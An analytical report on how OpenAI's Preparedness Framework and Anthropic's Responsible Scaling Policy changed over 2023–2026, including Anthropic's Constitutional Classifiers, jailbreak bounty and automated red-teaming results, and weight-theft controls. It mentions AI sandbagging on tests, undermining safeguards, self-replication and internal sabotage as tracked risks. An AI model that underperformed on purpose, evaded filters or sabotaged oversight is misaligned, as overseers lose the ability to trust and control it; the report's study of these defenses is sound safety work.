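If a model reaches Critical in any of the three tracked categories, the 2025 framework still requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The new wording is firmer in one way because it drops the 2023 exemption for "safety-enhancing development".

The clause uses the word "specified", so on its own it would let OpenAI resume as soon as it had written down a standard, whether or not it had met it. Other passages require safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so under the rules as a whole OpenAI must write a Critical standard and then meet it.

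But OpenAI had not written that standard. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards only for High, and the company said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. In 2023 the target was at least written down in advance, because safeguards had to bring the model down to "high" and the document described that level. The 2025 version leaves the target to be set later, perhaps by people whose training run is halted until they decide.

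The trigger for a pause also became less clear. Under the 2023 framework, if OpenAI forecast that a model would reach Critical, it had to stop training until safeguards were ready. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must still add safeguards during development in response to a forecast, but the instruction to halt is tied to reaching the threshold. Mowshowitz objected that a pause is useful only if it comes before a model reaches Critical.

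The promised update was late. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity.

### Where the thresholds moved

OpenAI also redefined High and Critical themselves, and the direction differs by subject.

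For biological and chemical weapons, a model now reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. The fixed date makes the rule stricter, because without it OpenAI could compare each new model with the previous year's chatbots and conclude that it added little. Models might then never reach the threshold, even as the total help available grew.

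Mowshowitz thought these thresholds had been strengthened and made more sense. Two omissions point the other way:

- In 2023 a model also reached "high" if it enabled an expert to develop any novel threat. OpenAI treated a weak new threat as an early sign of catastrophic ones. In 2025 only a "highly dangerous" novel threat counts, and it counts as Critical.
- In 2023 a model that enabled anyone at all to create a known threat was "critical". That ability no longer appears under Critical, so it would now count as High. OpenAI could keep developing such a model under High security controls.

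Mowshowitz considered the cybersecurity thresholds "essentially unchanged", but one important edit makes the Critical threshold easier to reach. Under the 2023 version, a model had to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any system could be shown to do. The 2025 version requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described Astra in almost these terms when it placed the model at Critical.

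OpenAI loosened its rule on AI research by raising the ability needed to reach the Critical level. In 2023, fully autonomous research was enough, such as finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed for a given result. By 2025, OpenAI required either a "superhuman" research scientist or a fivefold acceleration in progress, sustained for several months. At that pace, an advance like the one from its o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have made about three such advances before it met the acceleration requirement.

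OpenAI calls the acceleration test a lagging indicator, so it is meant as a backstop for the first test. The first test therefore matters more, but an AI that only matches good human researchers might not pass it.

### The dangers OpenAI stopped tracking

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning that no one could have done the same thing with the tools of about 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it at once or could not feasibly remedy it. OpenAI said that Meta's framework partly informed the list.

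These criteria are an improvement on 2023, when OpenAI gave only a loose rationale for its categories, but they favor dangers that people already understand. Dangers that no one knows how to test for can be just as serious, and the old search for unknown unknowns was meant to find them. OpenAI still reviews its categories when it learns something significant, but it has dropped the ongoing search, and the change log doesn't mention the removal.

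The most disputed removal from the framework was persuasion. Under the 2023 version, a model rated "high" if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and "critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI had rated o1 "medium" for persuasion, the highest rating at which the old rules allowed a release. In 2025 it left persuasion to its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

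Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the change looked like a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution argued that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and in authoritarian states. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a more ambiguous danger than help with a biological attack.

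The researcher's argument works for ordinary propaganda, which a company can detect and stop after it starts, but it works less well at the old "critical" level. Mowshowitz pointed out that a model at that level might persuade people not to undo the harm, which would make the harm irremediable in practice. OpenAI could have kept that level and dropped the lower ones, but it removed the only rule in its framework that could have stopped a release over persuasion.

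Five other abilities became research categories: acting alone over long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI promised to study them and to share summaries of its findings "where feasible". The framework sets no High or Critical thresholds for these abilities, and it lists measures for them under the heading "potential response". Some of these measures are substantial, such as a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model that is already High in a tracked category can also act alone over long periods. But none of these abilities is enough by itself to stop a release or a training run.

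The 2025 framework weakened OpenAI's requirements for models that can self-replicate. The 2023 framework rated a model "critical" if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, and OpenAI could not develop such a model further without safeguards. Under the 2025 framework, the listed response to that ability is to start tracking it. OpenAI said the threat was not yet well enough understood for a tracked category. Anthropic had taken a similar view six months earlier, when it downgraded its own replication test. Mowshowitz disagreed and cited a new benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence that models were getting close.

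### Fewer fixed tests, and a missing report

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and wrote on X that it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also said he was "overall happy" to see the update, which OpenAI had not strictly been required to make.

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a narrower set of examples. An attacker can use this to remove a model's refusals or teach it specialized skills, so testing a fine-tuned version gives a better idea of the worst someone could do. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. The 2025 framework calls for tests that use a version that almost never refuses, the best available tools, and methods that match the access attackers are expected to have, such as "doing finetuning if the weights will be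 released".

Adler was therefore right in substance, except that the framework still calls for OpenAI to fine-tune a model for testing before releasing its weights. He was also right that OpenAI made the change "quietly". In the change log, OpenAI says it has provided "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities, but doesn't say it has narrowed a promise.

OpenAI did run such tests when the exception applied. METR (2025) reviewed the company's methods for testing whether someone could maliciously fine-tune its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR made 17 recommendations, which OpenAI had asked it to limit to changes the company could make in 14 business days.

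Matching the test to expected access makes sense for a model that customers can use only through OpenAI's servers. But someone who steals the weights can fine-tune them however they like. OpenAI decides how heavily to guard a model partly by testing what it can do. If a model would reach High capability only after fine-tuning, the new tests could miss that, and OpenAI might protect the weights less than the fine-tuned model would require.

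OpenAI also loosened its testing schedule. In 2023 it said it would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. The 2025 framework sets no fixed interval. OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning now let it improve models with less training. That is a good argument against relying on compute alone, but it supports adding another trigger rather than removing the compute trigger, as OpenAI did.

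OpenAI made more definite promises about publishing results than it had in 2023. For major deployments, it said it would release the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked category and its reasons for going ahead. For models past the High threshold, it said it would also describe the safeguards. It reserved the right to summarize or redact this information.

That same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The new framework covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release. It gives examples of frontier models but does not define the term, and the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. GPT-4.1 may well have been less dangerous than models OpenAI had already tested, but outsiders had no report to check this against. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used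 the word "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

### The exception for rivals

OpenAI's argument for the new exception is that another developer might release a model with High or Critical abilities and weak safeguards. That would raise the danger to everyone, and OpenAI's own precautions would then do less to reduce it. In that case, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for the same type of capability if it meets four conditions:

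1. It rigorously confirms that the rival has done this.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, responded in a statement to Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused the companies of openly racing to build AI that no one could control while admitting the risks. He criticized the race as a whole and did not address the four conditions. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signaling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone".

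Mowshowitz was more sympathetic. He thought the exception could create good incentives, because OpenAI would have to admit publicly that it was taking less care and, in effect, accuse another company of recklessness. He wanted OpenAI to name that company and explain what it was doing. He also worried that two developers might each call the other reckless, and suggested that a trusted third party make the comparison.

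The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, since outsiders can see whether OpenAI has made it. The second condition is weaker than it looks because once a rival's model is available without safeguards, almost any new release adds little to the overall risk, unless OpenAI's much larger audience includes people who would never have found the rival's version. The fourth condition requires OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the rival, but they can be only slightly stronger, so if the rival had almost none, OpenAI would need very few.

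Rivals can also affect a decision in a less noticed way. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group considers whether safeguards are sufficient, it must take into account "the baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models that are past the thresholds. OpenAI doesn't explain how much weight this should have, and the four conditions don't apply to it. The group could, in principle, accept weaker safeguards because similar models are already available, and treat this as an ordinary finding that requires no public acknowledgement.

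OpenAI's 2025 framework includes an exception that allows it to lower its safety standard in response to competition. The 2023 framework had no provision for this.

### Does the framework guarantee anything?

The most systematic criticism came from *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri et al., 2025), which analyzes the framework using a method from the study of designed objects. The method examines an object's "affordances", meaning what it lets a particular person do in particular circumstances. For example, a speed bump encourages drivers to slow down, while a locked gate refuses them entry. The paper sorts the framework's clauses by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest categories because no one can work around them.

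Researchers compared the dangers OpenAI evaluates with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 types. They found that OpenAI prioritized evaluating some risks in three of those types. They also examined what the framework lets OpenAI's leaders, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee do. They found that it makes many requests but does not require anyone to evaluate or reduce a risk. The chief executive appoints the advisory group, controls its resources, can reject its advice and can act without it.

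The researchers' description of the chief executive's power is accurate and important. Their headline finding is less informative because it follows largely from their method. They argue that the framework can't require anything, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of every voluntary policy, however strict, so this test can't distinguish a good framework from a bad one.

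In 2023, OpenAI explicitly allowed the release of models with medium abilities. The researchers also conclude that the 2025 framework "encourages" such releases because OpenAI deleted the word "medium" from it, but the deletion didn't change the policy. They acknowledge that they analyzed only the 2025 version, so their results can't show whether OpenAI lowered its requirements.

The 2023 version gave OpenAI's leaders the same final say, in almost the same words, and the board could overrule them under both versions. The rules changed in smaller ways. In 2023 the leaders were to consult the board when appointing the Safety Advisory Group, while the 2025 version has them make the appointments and doesn't mention consultation. The board was also to receive the relevant documents without having to ask, whereas in 2025 its committee gets "visibility into processes" and may require reports. In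 its change log, OpenAI describes its revision of these rules as a clarification.

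## When did a requirement produce new safeguards?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both built new safeguards when they could not yet meet one of their own requirements. This is the strongest evidence against the charge that developers lower their requirements when it is time to meet them. The best-documented example is the set of filters that Anthropic developed for ASL-3 and switched on in May 2025.

When Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard in 2023, it had no proven way to meet it. Companies trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, but universal jailbreaks could get around the refusals. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes these jailbreaks as "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use" at the time.

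### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described Anthropic's solution, which is to have separate AI models read each conversation and block dangerous content. Anthropic makes these filters in four steps:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. In chemistry, for example, the filters should allow an explanation of a high-school topic and block help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
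2. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse writes sample questions and answers for each category.
3. Other programs translate, rephrase and disguise the samples, so that the filters learn to recognize the same content in many forms.
4. Researchers train the filters on these samples and on a large pool of harmless conversations, which teaches them to leave ordinary users alone.

One filter checks the user's question and another checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the answer stops. Users can still read answers as they appear because the filter doesn't need the complete text.

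The written list also makes the filters easier to update. If Anthropic learns of a new danger, it can add a category and generate new samples instead of collecting real ones.

### Two versions, two sets of results

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the filters, and neither version achieved all of the paper's best results.

The first was a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers invited 405 people to try to break its protections, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get ten forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports achieved this. The most successful participant, with all attempts combined, got six of the ten questions answered in about as much detail as an unguarded model gives. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720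 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but warned that this could be too high because it relied partly on participants' own reports.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic couldn't have used it in a product.

For the second version, the researchers used smaller filters and a longer list of permitted content. They tested it on 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts of kinds that the filters had not been trained on. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

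These drawbacks are small enough for a commercial product, but the human red-teamers had not attacked this version, and people can adapt after each failure in a way that a fixed set of attacks can't. Anthropic later ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, which showed that the filters made a universal jailbreak slow and difficult but not impossible. Of the 339 participants who got past the filters on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimated that these four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average.

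### A cheaper version

Anthropic kept improving the filters after it met the requirement. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems. The first was similar to the 2025 design. The second used a single filter that judged each answer together with the question. The third sent all traffic through a small filter and passed only suspicious conversations to a larger one. The fourth used a "probe" as its first check, a simple calculation on the model's internal signals as it writes, which takes almost no extra computation.

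| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system would add less than 1% to the cost of running a model, assuming the older design added about 24%, as in the 2025 paper. The researchers measured its refusal rate by running it silently on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of that traffic to the larger filter.

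The evidence that the final system is also harder to break is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, which the researchers defined as an attack that gets more than five of eight questions answered in substantial detail. At the older design's rate, they would have found about 3.7. If the attempts were comparable and the final system were no harder to break, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. Experts working outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, so a good result from one group of testers isn't conclusive.

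### Activating ASL-3

After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It applied them to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says Opus 4 was clearly better than earlier models at some tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not come close to the threshold for requiring ASL-3 safeguards.

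Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 a precaution. It had not determined that the model was dangerous enough to need them, and it reserved the right to remove them if the model turned out not to. But Anthropic had less choice than "precaution" suggests, because its policy put the burden of proof on the company, and it couldn't show that the model was far enough below the threshold. The rule worked as intended here, since uncertainty led to more protection.

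Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Many were standard practice, such as requiring two people to approve access. One that Anthropic described as more specific to AI limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are very large, so a thief who has broken in must either copy them slowly or cause a surge in traffic that reveals the theft. As a hypothetical example, copying one terabyte at ten megabytes per second would take about 28 hours.

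Anthropic called these limits "preliminary" and expected to tighten them until stealing the weights unnoticed became very difficult. It said imposing them had also forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems. The requirement therefore led to new security work, even though Anthropic had narrowed the same requirement eight days earlier by excluding insiders with access to the weights.

### How strictly Anthropic read its own standard

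The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to make its models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" their dangerous abilities. In its safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this as putting "significant obstacles" in the most likely routes to harm. It acknowledged that others could reasonably read the standard more strictly, but argued that the drawbacks of a stricter reading would be out of proportion to the benefits.

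Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days, partly because it planned to fix jailbreaks quickly. In one experiment, researchers trained a filter on machine-written variations of earlier attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes, although deploying one could take days. Anthropic also judged, though it said it was uncertain, that an attacker would need help over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that lasted a day would be of limited use.

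At launch, the filters covered only biological weapons, while the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic relied on its other safeguards for those, including the model's training to refuse, and said it was considering wider filters.

The filters might not have passed Anthropic's 2023 test, which required that expert attackers fail to get past them. By launch, red-teamers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic had remedies for all of them. In tests, the new filters blocked 98.3% of a set of previously successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, which is good evidence of progress. But by then Anthropic was applying its looser standard of October 2024, and it judged its own compliance.

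Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection to the 2026 version of the policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complaining that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. With ASL-3, outsiders could at least read the argument and the test results behind it.

### Eleven months without filters on one route

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem.

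Anthropic then had a Claude model search the conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but that similar failures were now more likely to exist.

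The discovery also led Anthropic to revise an earlier safety assessment. In February 2026, in the first of its periodic public Risk Reports on the dangers of its models, Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low". It now says the rating should have been "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) calls this "a quiet retroactive downgrade".

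This accident weakens the claim that Anthropic fully met its standard, though it doesn't support the charge that Anthropic lowered the standard on purpose. In May 2025 the company had said it would take stock of its deployed models and keep testing whether its safeguards worked consistently across products, but it missed a route used by tens of thousands of people for most of a year.

Anthropic has nonetheless kept the requirement in later revisions of its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". The Next Web reported that Anthropic had loosened the biology safeguards on one public model in 2026, which the policy allows only if the remaining safeguards are at least as strong as the 2025 ones.

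### OpenAI's filter for biology

OpenAI first treated a product as having High capability in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI's 2025 framework therefore required safeguards before the release.

OpenAI's answer included a two-stage filter. As Cunningham and colleagues describe the company's design, a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation is about biology, and a slower, more expensive one examines only the conversations that are. This saves money because most people don't ask ChatGPT about biology. Anthropic's later system saves money in a similar way, but its first stage checks for attempts to extract dangerous weapons information instead of flagging a whole subject.

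OpenAI had a requirement, a release that depended on it and a new safeguard in place, so this case also counts against the charge that developers lower their requirements instead of pausing. It is weaker evidence that the requirement led to an invention, because Anthropic had published its method six months earlier and OpenAI was adapting a familiar kind of tool. The design also can't show how much risk remained.

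### Red-teaming by machine

Since February 2026, Anthropic's RSP has required it to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals with target dates. One goal was to develop an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic set this goal on 19 February 2026 with a target of 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company had "moderate confidence" of success and already had "a technical path in mind".

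In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the goal early. It had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties that ran from April to September. The comparison covered 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

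The comparison was demanding because it set one system against the best submission from the whole human group for each combination. But a universal jailbreak has to work across many questions, and Anthropic doesn't say in its summary whether any single method the system found did. Anthropic checked the result itself, as set out in the goal. In its announcement, it names no outside reviewer and promises a fuller account later.

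The new system tests safeguards, and it makes users safer only if Anthropic fixes what it finds. Anthropic had earlier measured the strength of its filters partly by how many hours skilled people needed to get past them. That measure is less informative if a machine can do better in two days than people did in months, because a well-funded attacker might build one too.

### Goals that Anthropic delayed or retired

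Anthropic archives its former Roadmap goals with their original wording, so readers can check the other results. "Claude's Constitution" in the table is a document about how Claude should behave, separate from the list used to train the filters.

| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Plan a small research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September; prototype built, with little work on physical security |
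| Prototype a way to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Review how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Report finished on 29 March; no new public goal followed |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| Check that training follows Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |

The clearest shortfall is in the last row. Anthropic had said it would "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models behave as intended, for example by checking whether its methods could detect a model deliberately trained to misbehave. It did some of this work but, by its own account, less than it had intended. It had also planned a systematic check of its training data. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so it was reasonable for Anthropic to stop running it routinely.

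Anthropic also loosened part of this goal in July, though it called the change a clarification. It had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the changed version, which can be much later.

Anthropic postponed the security plan ten days before it was due. It said the same staff could do more good by making many smaller security improvements sooner. This may well be true, but it is hard to check because Anthropic has redacted parts of the Roadmap. The company says it will try not to weaken goals "simply because we can't execute", but it could easily present an inability to execute as a change of priorities. To its credit, it disclosed all of these changes.

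### Did the requirements cause the work?

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had developed its classifiers to comply with ASL-3, a safety standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In a footnote to their paper on the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues also describe the research as part of the company's RSP commitments. The policy came sixteen months before the paper, which fits this account. But Anthropic was defending its policy when it made the 2026 statement, and it had other reasons to want better classifiers, including its reputation.

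The scope of the filters is better evidence that the requirement produced them. Anthropic aimed them at the weapons named in the ASL-3 threshold and left out cyberattacks, which it had removed from that threshold in October 2024. A company worried mainly about its reputation would probably have started with more common kinds of abuse. Anthropic may have considered biological weapons a more urgent danger, but even then, its policy made protection against them a condition for release.

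Anthropic's requirement prompted the research, and the results may then have influenced what Anthropic considered sufficient. It published its interpretation of the standard in May 2025, when it already knew what its filters could do. OpenAI's case is closer to codifying existing work, because both the method and the demand for a safeguard already existed when its new framework took effect.

All three successes had a deadline close enough to affect decisions. ASL-3 and OpenAI's filter were tied to particular product releases, and the red-teaming goal was due in less than a year. The developers also had a plausible technical way to meet each requirement by the time its deadline approached, though Anthropic first had to find one for ASL-3, much as carmakers had to develop the catalytic converter. The cost was also bearable, and Anthropic said it had implemented ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable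 costs".

Anthropic doubted that it could do the same at higher levels. After early work on the high-security research environment, it was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, although by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. In February 2026 it cited a report by the research organization RAND on protecting model weights from the most capable states. RAND had judged its highest security standard "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting the RSP before its models reached those levels.

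## What replaced Anthropic's promise to pause?

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP took effect on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. The new version still describes the safeguards that Anthropic believes would keep the risk low, but now as recommendations to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic replaced the old promise with a list of measures that it plans to take regardless of its rivals, a set of public safety goals, and regular reports on how dangerous its models are. It also makes a narrower promise to delay, which depends on what its rivals do.

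Anthropic said the change was "driven by a collective action problem". It argued that if one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, published his own defense of it the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

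### Plans and recommendations

Anthropic now lists four dangerous abilities. For each one, it sets out what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
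| Helping expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers | Make a similar argument for well-resourced attackers, with security probably near RAND's level SL4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems that have wide access inside an organization | Report on the models' abilities, behavior and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier |
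| Automating or dramatically speeding up research | Run ambitious security projects, log and analyze its AI development, test its models' behavior and improve its red-teaming | Make a strong argument covering top-tier states, malicious insiders and the models themselves, with security probably near SL4 |

To see what the split changes, suppose Anthropic trains a model that could help a moderately funded team of experts create a new and far deadlier weapon. Suppose also that Anthropic's security would stop a criminal gang, but not a state, from stealing the model.

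In version 2.2, the closest threshold was for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 protections. It never clearly defined these protections, but Williams and Freund equate the security part with SL4, a standard in RAND's report on protecting model weights that is meant to stop states from stealing them. Anthropic's security in this example would have fallen short. According to Karnofsky, declaring that a model had crossed this threshold would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down by itself, though it could have tried to use its exception for careless rivals.

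Under version 3.0, Anthropic plans to widen its filters and other ASL-3 protections to cover the most likely routes to such a weapon. It will also identify the most worrying routes and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. Because SL4 security is only a recommendation, Anthropic could train and release the model without first securing it against theft by a state, as long as it discussed the shortfall in a public report.

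The old threshold concerned state programmes, while the new one can apply to smaller groups, but only if the weapon could do far more damage than past catastrophes. If a model meets both thresholds, the new text permits a release that the old text would have blocked unless Anthropic used its exception.

Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations for known weapons and sabotage. It makes no such forecast for new weapons or automated research, the two abilities for which it recommends SL4. Anthropic no longer requires itself to build these harder protections, though it kept the ones it had already built.

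The new policy also lists fewer dangers. Williams and Freund point out that it drops radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. The policy doesn't explain why, but they suggest that Anthropic may no longer think these dangers are likely to cause a catastrophe.

### When Anthropic would still delay a model

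In Appendix A of the new policy, Anthropic describes three scenarios in which its rivals' behavior would affect its own:

1. Anthropic is in the lead. It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
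2. Its competitors are careful. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.
3. A competitor has a better safeguard. Anthropic has strong evidence of this and could match the safeguard at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to do so but will not necessarily delay anything.

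Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, Anthropic judges this only by AI research. A model could therefore help experts make a new pandemic weapon without counting as highly capable, and Anthropic would have no duty to delay it even if the company were a year ahead of every rival.

Anthropic also doesn't have to delay if at least one careless competitor has a comparable model. It left this case out deliberately, since it rewrote the policy to prepare for it. But the standard of evidence means that Anthropic doesn't have to delay when it is unsure about its rivals either. It must delay only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close or strong evidence that every rival is careful, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell. Appendix A therefore leaves Anthropic free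 to continue when it has doubts about its rivals, whereas under the old policy, doubts about its own model led it to add safeguards.

Karnofsky sees this part of the policy as a signal of Anthropic's intentions rather than a solution to the coordination problem, and he thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both small.

In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April 2026, Anthropic added that the three scenarios did not prevent it from being cautious in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Nothing in version 3.0 had stopped Anthropic from pausing, so the addition gave it no new power or duty. In its changelog, Anthropic describes the revision as mostly clarification.

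Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would now pause if it could not meet even the commitments it makes regardless of what its rivals do.

### Goals and reports

Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments". It publicly grades its own progress toward them, and missing a goal does not delay a model.

Karnofsky thinks the goals can still push the company to act. In his experience, the old policy worked mainly because everyone at Anthropic knew that its leaders had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to remain a strong incentive, though a weaker one than having to stop training. He also thinks people work harder towards a target they can reach, just as they run faster when trying to beat a personal record than when trying to beat the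 world record. He concedes that some colleagues doubt this and that the question is open.

The other new requirement is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and any models used only inside the company that pose significant additional risks. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human involvement.

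In a Risk Report, Anthropic must assess how much risk remains from each danger after its safeguards. It must disclose when that risk is significant in absolute terms, even if its own model adds little to the risk from rivals' models, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risk. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025, it had to argue that it met a standard. Risk Reports don't require this, so Anthropic could conclude that a model is dangerous and explain that it will release it anyway.

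Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what to do about the models it covers. But if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. This is a real check because people outside management can veto a decision that rests on the argument Anthropic is most likely to use when the risk is high. Anthropic gave the Trust further powers in version 3.2.

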